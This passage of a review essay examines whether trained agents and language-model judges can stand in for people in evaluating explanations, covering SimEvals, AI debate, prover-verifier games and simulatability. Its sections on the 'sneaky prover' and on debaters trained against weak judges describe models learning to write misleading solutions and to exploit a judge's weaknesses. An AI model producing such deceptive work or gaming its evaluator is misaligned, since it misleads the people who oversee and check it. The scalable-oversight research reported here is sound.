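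Later papers name different methods as the best in this table. Chen and colleagues report that LIME helped people most with forward simulation, the task of predicting the model's output. But their figure comes from the first column, which pools forward and counterfactual answers, so it isn't a forward-simulation result. They also left out Prototype on the ground that it did not outperform the standard methods, which is true only for census records. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite the same study as finding Prototype better for counterfactual simulation, which matches the last column.

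Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 7. LIME and Composite got the highest ratings, but ratings did not predict whether people would answer correctly. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

### Predicting the income model

The agents' scores put the explanations in the same order as the pooled human results. With 1,000 training observations, the agent scored 100% with LIME, 93.7% with Anchors and 88.7% with neither, compared with 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7% for humans. The agents' order was the same with 16 training observations.

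This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the agents and the people did different tasks. The agent saw the explanation when it predicted the model's output. Hase and Bansal hid the explanation from people in the forward test, because a LIME explanation includes an estimate of that output, and someone who sees the estimate can make the prediction with little thought. Chen and colleagues' agent received that estimate too. When they gave the agent only LIME's feature weights, its accuracy with 100 training observations fell from 100% to 91.8%, below the 94.7% it reached with Anchors. LIME moved back ahead only at 1,000 observations, by 96.3% to 93.7%. The differences between Anchors and the weights-only version are close to the margins of error, but they show that LIME's clear lead in this comparison depended on its estimate of the model's output.

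### Furniture prices

The other two comparisons are better evidence because Chen and colleagues ran the human studies themselves and gave people and agents the same kind of items. They recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each study, 20 per condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

In the first study, workers saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and were asked whether the price would rise if the length increased. Chen and colleagues used only two features because people in pilots had struggled with three or more. Some workers also saw an importance score for each feature, from LIME, SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM). SHAP takes the difference between the item's predicted price and the average price and divides it among the features. A GAM has a separate curve for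 each feature and predicts by adding up their values, which also serve as the explanation.

The prices came from a formula in which price rose with length up to a certain point and then fell, or fell and then rose. Every item had its own formula and its own model trained on it, which kept the agent from memorising a single pattern.

Suppose the price peaks at a length of 12 and drops by the square of the distance from the peak. An item of length 12.5 is close to the peak, so its length pushes its price above average, and by Chen and colleagues' formula SHAP would give length a score of about +8. Yet making the item longer would lower its price. LIME fits a straight line to the model's outputs around the item, and the line slopes downwards, so LIME's score for length is negative and correctly shows that a longer item would have a lower price.

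| | Agent, 1,000 training items | People | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 | 30.3 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 | 23.5 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 | 17.8 |
| No explanation | 60.3 | 48.6 | 11.7 |

LIME was far ahead for both agents and people. Among people, its lead over each of the other conditions was significant (p < 0.01). But results varied widely among the workers who saw LIME scores, with a standard deviation of 28 points, and Chen and colleagues think that many of these workers, though not all, worked out how to use the scores.

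The comparison of LIME with no explanation only just meets the condition, described earlier, under which a stand-in must keep the human order. The two calibration errors differ by 18.6 points, and the human gap is 20.8. Because the errors differ in the same direction as the human scores, they widened the agent's gap to 39.4 points. Using the agent to estimate how much LIME helps people would therefore have given nearly twice the benefit measured in humans.

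For SHAP against no explanation, the condition fails. People did 7.2 points worse with SHAP, the errors differ by 11.8 points, and the agent did 4.6 points better. The agent's order for the three weak conditions (SHAP, GAM, none) is the exact reverse of the human order. With 16 training items, though, the agent's order was none, GAM, SHAP, just like the human one. Counting all four conditions, the rank correlation with people is 0.2 at 1,000 items and 1 at 16. Neither order is reliable. The agents' scores had margins of about two to three points, and with 20 workers per condition the human study could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points between the weak conditions. (Chen and colleagues' p-values for these pairs do not fit their means, since the widest of the three gaps has the highest p-value, but none of the gaps is large enough to be significant.)

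### Faulty training data

The remaining question was whether a model that predicts income had learned from faulty data. For some people with high incomes, the data gave the average age, 38, instead of their real age. In an earlier study, four of 11 data scientists noticed this fault while exploring a model with SHAP and GAM tools, but the study did not test the tools separately.

The explanation of a single person's record reveals little about such a fault. The agent scored only 63.2% when it saw one record with its SHAP scores, 84% with 10 records, and 99.8% with 100. Chen and colleagues therefore showed workers plots of the explanations for 1,000 records at a time. This use of agents doesn't depend on their resembling people, since it only establishes how much data a plot must contain for the fault to be detectable.

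| | Agent, 1,000 records | People |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| Model's predictions only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

SHAP and GAM beat LIME for both agents and people, and the differences were significant for people (p = 0.041 and 0.036). LIME was hardly any use here but was the best explanation for the furniture question, so the agents did not simply favour one method across tasks. An agent that ranked conditions at random would pick the best condition in the furniture study one time in four, the best pair in this study one time in six, and both about once in 24 attempts. This is decent evidence that agents can detect large differences between explanations, but it is limited because Chen and colleagues already had reasons to expect which explanations would do well on the questions they chose.

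Some groups of people scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The workers who saw only the model's predictions got 40.7% (upper confidence limit about 46%), and those who saw SHAP scores in the furniture study got 41.4% (upper limit about 48%). They had probably settled on a wrong rule. An agent trained on enough correct answers would drop such a rule or learn to ignore the explanation, so its score can't be used to tell whether an explanation misleads people.

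### Information available and information used

Chen and colleagues say that an agent's score measures predictive information, not whether a person can use it. They advise researchers to look only at statistically significant differences between agents and to discount the scores of complicated explanations, which may hold more information than a person can take in. They also advise checking separately that an explanation is faithful to the model, since an unfaithful one could mislead people and still let an agent score well.

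Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make the distinction exact. They imagine an ideal agent that knows how every signal relates to the right answer and always makes the best decision. The value of a signal is that agent's expected score with the signal minus its expected score without it. Write R(X, Ŷ) for its score when it knows a case's features X and the model's output Ŷ, and let Z be an explanation computed from those two. Then

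R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent, which could work it out from the information it already has. When an explanation does help people, they must not have been making full use of the features. Guo and colleagues call an explanation's actual effect on people's decisions its behavioural value, which only a study with people can measure.

An ideal agent gains nothing from the explanations, but Chen and colleagues' agents gained a lot in the income task. They had at most 1,000 examples from which to learn how the model behaves, and the explanations saved them some of that learning. With enough examples, an agent could predict the model's output from the records alone, and the gain would disappear.

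The furniture task is different, because every item had its own model and the agent saw only one price from it. LIME runs the model on other measurements near the item's, so its scores contain information that the item's measurements and price do not. SHAP scores also depend on the model, but at best they reveal how far the item is from the turning point and not which side it is on, which is what matters. Given the ranges from which Chen and colleagues drew the lengths and turning points, even a perfect reader of SHAP scores would get only about 62.5% of the answers right. The agent's 64.9% is within its margin of error of that limit, so it had extracted about all the useful information in the scores.

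Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether a task leaves room for improvement before testing any explanation on it. In their example, a physician uses chest X-rays to decide on a biopsy, and the ideal agent with all the patient's features scores about 25% higher than one that knows only how common the disease is. The explanations alone provided much less of this gain than the features did, and similar past cases provided more of it than LIME or SHAP scores. They warn that this ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

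### Fraud analysts

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the most realistic later test of SimEvals. In an earlier user study, professional analysts had reviewed 500 online purchases for fraud in each condition. For each purchase, they saw 112 features and a model's fraud score, and in three of the conditions they also saw the six features that an explanation method rated most important. None of the three methods improved on the score alone. Martin and colleagues trained agents on the same information and measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

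| Condition | Fraud model alone (%) | Agent (%) | Analysts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Score only | 13.3 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 16.4 | 10.3 | 11.6 |

The confidence intervals overlap widely in every column, and Martin and colleagues conclude that the agents reproduced the human study's negative result. They present this as initial evidence for running agents first, but acknowledge that their sample had limited statistical power. With intervals this wide, two null results would agree even if agents did not resemble people.

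Explanations don't affect the fraud model working alone, yet its losses range from 10.2% to 16.4% because each condition used different purchases. That range is wider than any difference among the agents or among the analysts. The agents' losses also rank the conditions in the same order as the fraud model's, so their ranking may only reflect which purchases were hard. The analysts did best with the score alone, which ranked third for the agents.

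The agents predicted an analyst's decisions on single purchases no better than the fraud model's score did. Martin and colleagues measured the chance that the agents or the fraud model would score a purchase the analyst called fraud higher than one the analyst did not. That chance was between 0.68 and 0.73 for the agents and between 0.70 and 0.73 for the fraud model.

The studies that measured people's accuracy show that agents and people agree on a few large gaps, but they show no clear agreement for student models. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) nonetheless uses the explanation gain of trained agents to approximate how useful the explanations would be to people, as does Sun (2026). Both justify this by an "established positive correlation" between the agents' results and human judgments of usefulness, which is a more general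 claim than those studies support. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that recent work has begun to replace the human recipient with a language model, which needs no training on the task.

### Can a low score rule out an explanation?

Screening works only if the explanations it discards would not have helped people. An agent gets the correct answers, sees far more examples than a person and doesn't tire, so an explanation that doesn't help the agent probably won't help a person either. In Chen and colleagues' two studies, the agent scored low in three explanation conditions (SHAP and GAM for furniture, LIME for the faulty data), and people scored below 50% in all three.

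But a low score can also mean that the agent failed to learn. When Chen and colleagues replaced their neural network with LightGBM, a decision-tree method, it scored 48% on the furniture task with LIME after 16 training items, the same as with no explanation. After 64 items it scored 99.6%. Stopping at 16 items would have meant rejecting the only explanation that helped people. On the faulty-data task, a network that concatenated the records instead of summing their representations scored 57.9% with SHAP, compared with 99.8% for the original network, and needed 4.5 times as much data to catch up. On another fault, in which two features carried the same information, the agent with GAM explanations averaged 71.9% with a margin of 25 points, which suggests that it solved the task in some runs and not in others. In the earlier study with data scientists, three of the 11 noticed this kind of fault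 while using SHAP and GAM tools.

People also bring knowledge that the agent lacks. Martin and colleagues expect agents and analysts to differ most where such knowledge matters, and Chen and colleagues point out that people still learn better than machines from many kinds of data. For example, an analyst might learn a lot from an explanation that names a suspicious address, while an agent trained on 1,000 purchases might learn nothing from it.

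An explanation may improve an agent's score only slightly because the score was already near its maximum. Chen and colleagues ran agents on a published study in which people looked for mislabelled photographs of dogs. An agent that saw the photograph and the classifier's predicted breed reached more than 95% accuracy, so adding an explanation could not have raised its score by much. A reasonable rule would be to discard an explanation only if several kinds of agent, trained on plenty of data, all score poorly with it, rather than because it improves their scores only slightly.

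Nofshin and colleagues give some evidence that simulated users can pick out the right explanations. Their simulated users were simpler stand-ins, small decision trees that could take in only a limited amount of information, and they used them to test different kinds of feature weights on three tasks. Weights that closely reproduce the model's behaviour did best in simulation for predicting the model's output and for checking whether it had used a forbidden feature. Weights that stay much the same between similar cases did best for predicting how the output would change if the case changed. They report that their study with real users confirmed these findings, and that the simulated users were most predictive of the participants who performed best.

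We learn little from this agreement about the explanations that a screen would discard. Nofshin and colleagues tested people only in conditions where the simulated users' scores had differed between explanation types, and they favoured test items that the simulated users got right with the expected best explanation and wrong with the others. The human study therefore could not detect a benefit to people in conditions where the simulation showed no difference. To measure how often screening discards a useful explanation, researchers would have to show people many explanations with which the agents had failed, in conditions not chosen for differences in the agents' scores.

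## Language models and people as judges of the same arguments and solutions

Chen and colleagues' agents had to train on correct answers before they could use an explanation. A language model can read an argument without this training, so researchers can give a model and a person the same text and compare their decision accuracy. The closest comparisons come from research on scalable oversight, which asks how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In these studies, the explanation is an argument for an answer or a worked solution, and the recipient decides whether the answer is right. Two of the studies, both from 2024, adjusted the text to suit a model, then showed it to people.

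### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Each question came with two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model, both given the story, argued for opposite answers, and a judge who had not seen the story chose between them. The debate lasted three rounds, and each debater could write at most 150 words per round. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the text exactly. Without the tool, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent story details to support it.

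They compared debate with two baselines. In consultancy, one model argued for one answer and responded to questions. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time and the judge did not know when, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. In the other baseline, the judge saw only the question and the two answers.

Khan and colleagues started with 30 paid annotators as human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their choices. After five weeks of earlier batches, these judges spent four weeks on 47 test questions, without feedback. The model judges answered the same questions. The table gives decision accuracy in percent. The calibration error is again the models' score minus the human score.

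| | People | Model judges | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60 | 48 | −12 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 | −24 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 | −12 |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models. The exact match is partly luck, since a model's accuracy on 47 questions has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, but both gains are large. Debate brought people closer than models to the accuracy they reach with the story. A model judge with the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. People with the story scored 89% in earlier work, hardly more than people reached with debate alone. Khan and colleagues treat 89% as a lower bound, because they kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. Even with a ceiling of 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap for people.

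Consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, raised people's scores by 18 points but models' scores by only 6, to 54%, which is close to the score of a judge who believes every consultant. Models therefore scored 22 points higher with debate than with consultancy, while people scored 10 points higher. The calibration errors for debate and consultancy differ by 12 points, more than the 10-point human gap, so the models were not guaranteed to rank the two methods in the same order as people. The order matched because the difference in errors happened to favour debate, the method with which people also scored higher.

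People were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the transcript, but model judges did worse when a model had questioned the debaters. People's confidence predicted their accuracy better than models' confidence did. When Khan and colleagues kept only human judgments of debate transcripts made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. People tended to be underconfident, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in every format.

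### Arguments selected to persuade a model

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. In their main method, a debater writes several versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, picks the one it rates as most convincing, regardless of which answer is correct. Across 20 debaters built from four language models, model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, including judges based on models other than GPT-4-Turbo. More persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate, because selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one.

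In the main human test, people read only arguments that GPT-4-Turbo had written and selected as the best of 16. The test shows that arguments selected by a model can help people, but it cannot show whether people follow the same curves. To find out whether the selection itself helped, researchers would have to give some people debates with unselected arguments.

Choosing among 16 versions is also a mild form of optimisation, because each version is something the debater might have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can change a model's writing much more.

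### Maths solutions written for a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning in two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly. The next round's verifier also trains on these solutions, so it has to learn to catch subtler errors. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in the main experiment had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

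Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether people could check the solutions. They showed 75 contractors problems with solutions and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without scratch paper or a calculator. The contractors were told to judge the whole solution and to guess if time ran out. The solutions came from the prover before training, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a comparison model trained only to get the right answer. At every stage, half the solutions that a contractor saw were wrong. No one worked for more than four hours or learned whether their judgments were right. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgments.

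Training the comparison model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training much of its text was unintelligible, although its answers were right. Contractors became slower and less accurate at checking its solutions, but faster and more accurate from round to round at checking the helpful prover's. The helpful prover's solutions included honest mistakes, so the contractors' accuracy covers both accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones.

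By the last round, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the untrained prover. The training had made the prover better at maths without making its work harder or easier to check than at the start. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a plain-language summary, states that the training "also made the text easier for humans to evaluate", which is true in comparison with the model trained only for correct answers. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than that model, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

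### The misleading solutions

According to the paper's abstract, people's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over training. One problem requires finding how many gallons of paint cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. A solution from a later round gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 and rounds up to 4 gallons, when the right figure is 2.875, or 3 gallons. As a result, the two people sharing the cost pay $100 each instead of $75. Every other step is sound, so the error is easy to miss in a hurry.

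The evidence for the fall is much weaker than the evidence on the helpful prover. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results, and the pilot can't separate these effects from a real fall. Fatigue would lower accuracy in later rounds even if the solutions were no more deceptive, while learning would raise it and could hide part of a real fall.

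If solutions that fool a verifier also fool people, researchers could use a model as a stand-in to look for misleading explanations before anyone reads them. If different solutions fool people, an explanation that passes the model's check could still mislead them.

In the same pilot, contractors judged solutions from a prover rewarded for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. The verifier grew harder to fool over the rounds, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly. The verifier's improvement was therefore not enough to predict an improvement in people, although the pilot's flaws apply to this result too.

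Training with a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that were hard to read, and training with a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute produced rambling nonsense. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor training settings caused both failures. Another plausible explanation is that the verifier must be weak enough to need clear steps but strong enough to check them, in which case the most capable model is not the best stand-in to train with.

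### Why optimised text is a harder test

When researchers compare a few fixed explanation types, a model can match the human ranking by luck. The explanations were also designed for people, so even a poor stand-in rarely has the chance to reward one that people can't use.

Optimisation gives it that chance many times, because reinforcement learning tries a huge number of texts. The helpful prover was trained this way for several rounds, and people still found its solutions easier to check than those of a model trained without a verifier. Fernandes and colleagues did not measure people's accuracy with their optimised highlights.

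Several features of the training helped keep the prover's text readable. The prover had already learned from human-written maths, and a small penalty discouraged it from drifting far from that starting point. Its reward also depended on the true answer. Most importantly, Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier in every round on solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers. Their result supports training against a stand-in that keeps learning, which most explanation studies don't do.

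The size of the human gain remains hard to predict from either study. In Khan and colleagues' study, the models' gain matched people's on debate but differed by a factor of three on consultancy. Kirchner and colleagues measured how often the verifier's top-rated solution was correct, but for the contractors they measured how often each judged a single solution correctly, so the two gains are not on the same scale. The verifier had also trained on the problem, while the contractors got no feedback.

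Both tasks also give the reader something to check, such as a quotation or a line of arithmetic. Many explanations, for example a list of influential features, contain nothing that the recipient can check independently. The 21 debate judges were practised and carefully chosen. The maths contractors worked under a time limit that did not apply to the verifier, and most of them might have judged nearly every solution correctly if given ten minutes per problem.

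### Similar accuracy, different judgments

Later studies used real-world questions on which people already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The language model GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancy, using scientific sources. Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

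After debate, GPT-4o scored 69.8% as a judge, almost the same as people, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 70.7%. Qwen scored 19 points higher after debate than after consultancy, compared with 10 points for people. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate's lead over consultancy was also about twice as large for model judges as for people.

Equal averages hid different answers. After debate, GPT-4o and the human judge gave the same verdict on 67.9% of claims. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other, would agree on

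0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of them. The observed agreement is only about ten points above that, so the model was often wrong on claims that people got right, and the reverse. Rahman and colleagues compare agreement with a 50% baseline, which makes it look stronger.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the background and beliefs of each participant. Accuracy after debate rose to 78.5%, but agreement with the participants did not improve (66.1%). At these levels of accuracy, the model and the participants would have agreed about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. Rahman and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models, but the judges were no better than the plain model as stand-ins for these participants.

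Researchers often justify model judges by how well they agree with people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses weaker language models to judge stronger ones, cites earlier work in which strong model judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares models' and people's ratings of the same debate speeches. When a model replaced one human rater, some models agreed with the remaining raters as well as people did, and one (Qwen-72B) agreed better. Strong models also gave lower scores than people did. None of these results measure decision accuracy, because a rating of a speech has no correct answer to check against.

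### Questions that models can already answer

The clearest disagreement so far between human and model judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each human judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again, while the model judges judged all 100 pairs. They recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

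| Judge | Accuracy before debate (%) | Accuracy after debate (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

The human gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and this group happened to start well below 50%. Two other groups that also read debates before discussing them with others started at 52% and 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, neither of which was significant. The average gain over the three groups is about 10 points. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

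Most of the model judges already knew the answers. This ceiling effect explains the small gains but not the losses. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with plenty of room to improve, fell to chance level.

Carro and colleagues lowered the models' accuracy before debate to about 50% by instructing them to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate then raised accuracy significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (by 9.9 points) and GPT-4o (by 7.1). Accuracy rose by only 1.0 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell by 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher who used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the stand-in would have come close to the human result, while one who used Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that debate is useless. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing with the instructions, although it was the only model to gain significantly without them.

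People and models also differed when they judged in groups. A majority vote after the debate raised the accuracy of human groups from 43.1% to 62.5%. For panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant change. A majority of the copies held the true belief in half of these panels.

Differences in what the judges already knew may explain why debate helped model and human judges equally in 2024 but not in 2026. In Khan and colleagues' study, neither kind of judge could know what happened in the story, so everything they learned about it came from the debaters. Model judges without help scored 48%, about the same as guessing. On public facts, Claude Opus 4.5 may know little that Claude Sonnet 4 does not, but it knows far more about mirror life than most people do. Carro and colleagues cite two findings consistent with this explanation.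 Debate between models does not reliably beat direct answering when the judge has the same information as the debaters, and it helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. A model judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for people if it lacks the same information they lack, which a researcher can arrange much more easily with an unpublished story than with a science question.

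### Training against model judges since 2024

Carro and colleagues also describe work that trains debaters by reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the judge. In one 2026 study, this raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. As with a sneaky maths solution, the effect on people of a transcript that wins by exploiting a weakness depends on whether they share that weakness, and Kirchner and colleagues' ten-person pilot is a poor basis for guessing.

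*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) follows up on the prover's training. It leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite the solutions in a form that a verifier can check. This avoids the loss of accuracy, and the rewritten solutions look clearer, but the paper leaves measuring that improvement with human readers to future work.

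## Language models that predict another model's answers from its explanations

To show that they understand a model, recipients have to predict the model's answers, whereas the judges of debates and maths solutions had to work out what was true. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when researchers asked whether it was, GPT-4 answered "no".

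*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses a test called counterfactual simulatability. A model answers a question and explains its answer. The recipient reads the question, answer and explanation and predicts how the model will answer some related questions. Researchers then put those questions to the model and score the predictions against its answers. A counterfactual here is a changed question, whereas in the SafeLimit studies it was a type of explanation.

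### Precision and generality

Some related questions fall outside what an explanation covers, and recipients can mark them as impossible to predict. The scores use only the remaining questions:

precision = share of predictions that match the model's answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The related questions ask whether penguins, sparrows, ostriches and bats can fly. Bats aren't birds, so the recipient makes no prediction for that question and predicts "yes" for the other three. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows but "no" for penguins and ostriches, one of the three predictions is right and precision is 1/3. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these three questions. One measure of similarity divides the number of words that two questions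 share by the number of different words in the pair, ignoring common words such as "can". Each pair shares one word, "fly", out of three, so generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

If the model had instead explained that eagles have powerful wings, the related questions might be whether bald eagles and golden eagles can fly. The model would probably answer "yes" to both, for a precision of 1. The questions share two words out of four, so generality is 1/2. This narrower explanation is more precise but helps the recipient predict answers to fewer questions.

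People disagree about which answers an explanation lets them predict. One model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it wasn't, because the explanation didn't give the lifespans of turtles and sharks. To reduce such disagreement, Chen, Zhong and colleagues told annotators to judge whether the explanation logically implies an answer, filling any gaps with their own general knowledge. Precision can therefore suffer when the explained model follows its own explanation but relies on different facts from the annotator.

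### How GPT-4 replaced the annotators

Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several facts, and Stanford Human Preference (SHP) involves predicting which of two replies to a post people preferred. Three crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying exam judged each related question. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make the same judgments and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

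| Who is compared | Kappa on StrategyQA | Kappa on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, so Chen, Zhong and colleagues used it as the only predictor on SHP but kept human annotators for StrategyQA. They suggest that GPT-4's higher agreement on SHP means its judgments are less noisy than people's.

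Matching human agreement was a low bar on SHP, where people agreed little with one another (kappa 0.265). If the annotators differed only through random noise, a predictor that always gave their consensus answer would reach a kappa of roughly √0.265 = 0.51 with each of them, whereas GPT-4 reached 0.296. On StrategyQA the corresponding figures are 0.71 and 0.486. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as another annotator would, but less well than their consensus would. These figures don't show whether GPT-4 and people would rank explanation methods in the same order.

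The main results are hard to compare because they come from different predictors. Average precision was 79.8% on StrategyQA, where people made the predictions, and 89.0% on SHP, where GPT-4 did. Chen, Zhong and colleagues suggest that precision depends on how complex the model's decision process is. But on SHP, GPT-4 was predicting either GPT-3.5 or itself, which may be easier than the task people had.

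They also had no condition without explanations, so it is unknown how much of the precision comes from the explanations. On StrategyQA, the explained models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, a recipient who ignored the explanations and gave the correct answers would have scored about 76%, close to the measured 79.8%.

One control showed that the content of the explanations mattered. When the researchers made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Plausibility did not predict precision. When people rated the plausibility of four explanations for the same question, the correlation between their ratings and precision was about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between two people's ratings.

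### Twenty-eight volunteers and two language models

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth added the missing comparison by having recipients predict a model's answers first without its explanation and then with it. The questions again came from StrategyQA, and the explained models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3.

Three language models each wrote one set of related questions, and four more sets came from controlled edits based on how people interpret conversation. One edit replaced a word with a near-synonym or a broader term, another changed "all" to "some", and a third added background facts. The fourth reversed an assumption in the question. For example, a question about whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley became one about whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of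 real pins.

The human study used 50 StrategyQA questions and only GPT-4's explanations. The table compares the 28 volunteers with the two language models that served as predictors, using averages for GPT-4's explanations. All figures are percentages, measured before and after the predictor saw the explanation.

| Predictor | Questions answered | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
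|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 → 84 | 44 → 74 | 84 → 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 → 82 | 55 → 72 | 84 → 87 |
| People | 100 → 100 | 61 → 63 | 61 → 63 |

Explanations appear to have helped the language models far more than the volunteers, by 30 and 17 points compared with 2. But the models could reply that they couldn't guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose "yes" or "no". Most of the models' gain came from answering more questions. If they had tossed a coin whenever they declined to guess, GPT-3.5-turbo would have gone from about 68% to 82% and GPT-4.1 from about 72% to 81%, roughly halving both gains. (These averages are approximate, because in a few of the reported conditions overall accuracy exceeds the share of questions answered, which the scoring rule should make impossible.)

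Explanations also made people more willing to commit themselves, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Because of how predictions were scored, the models' greater willingness to commit raised their accuracy, but the volunteers made only about 15 more correct predictions in 700, a gain of about 2 percentage points. If we treat the two rounds as independent, the standard error of that gain is about 2.6 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. The gain could also come from seeing each question a second time. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help both people and language models, but the evidence for people is weak.

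The volunteers' written reasons suggest that they tended to predict well when the explanation gave a rule they could apply directly to the new question, such as which programmes provide free school lunches. A vivid but irrelevant detail could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

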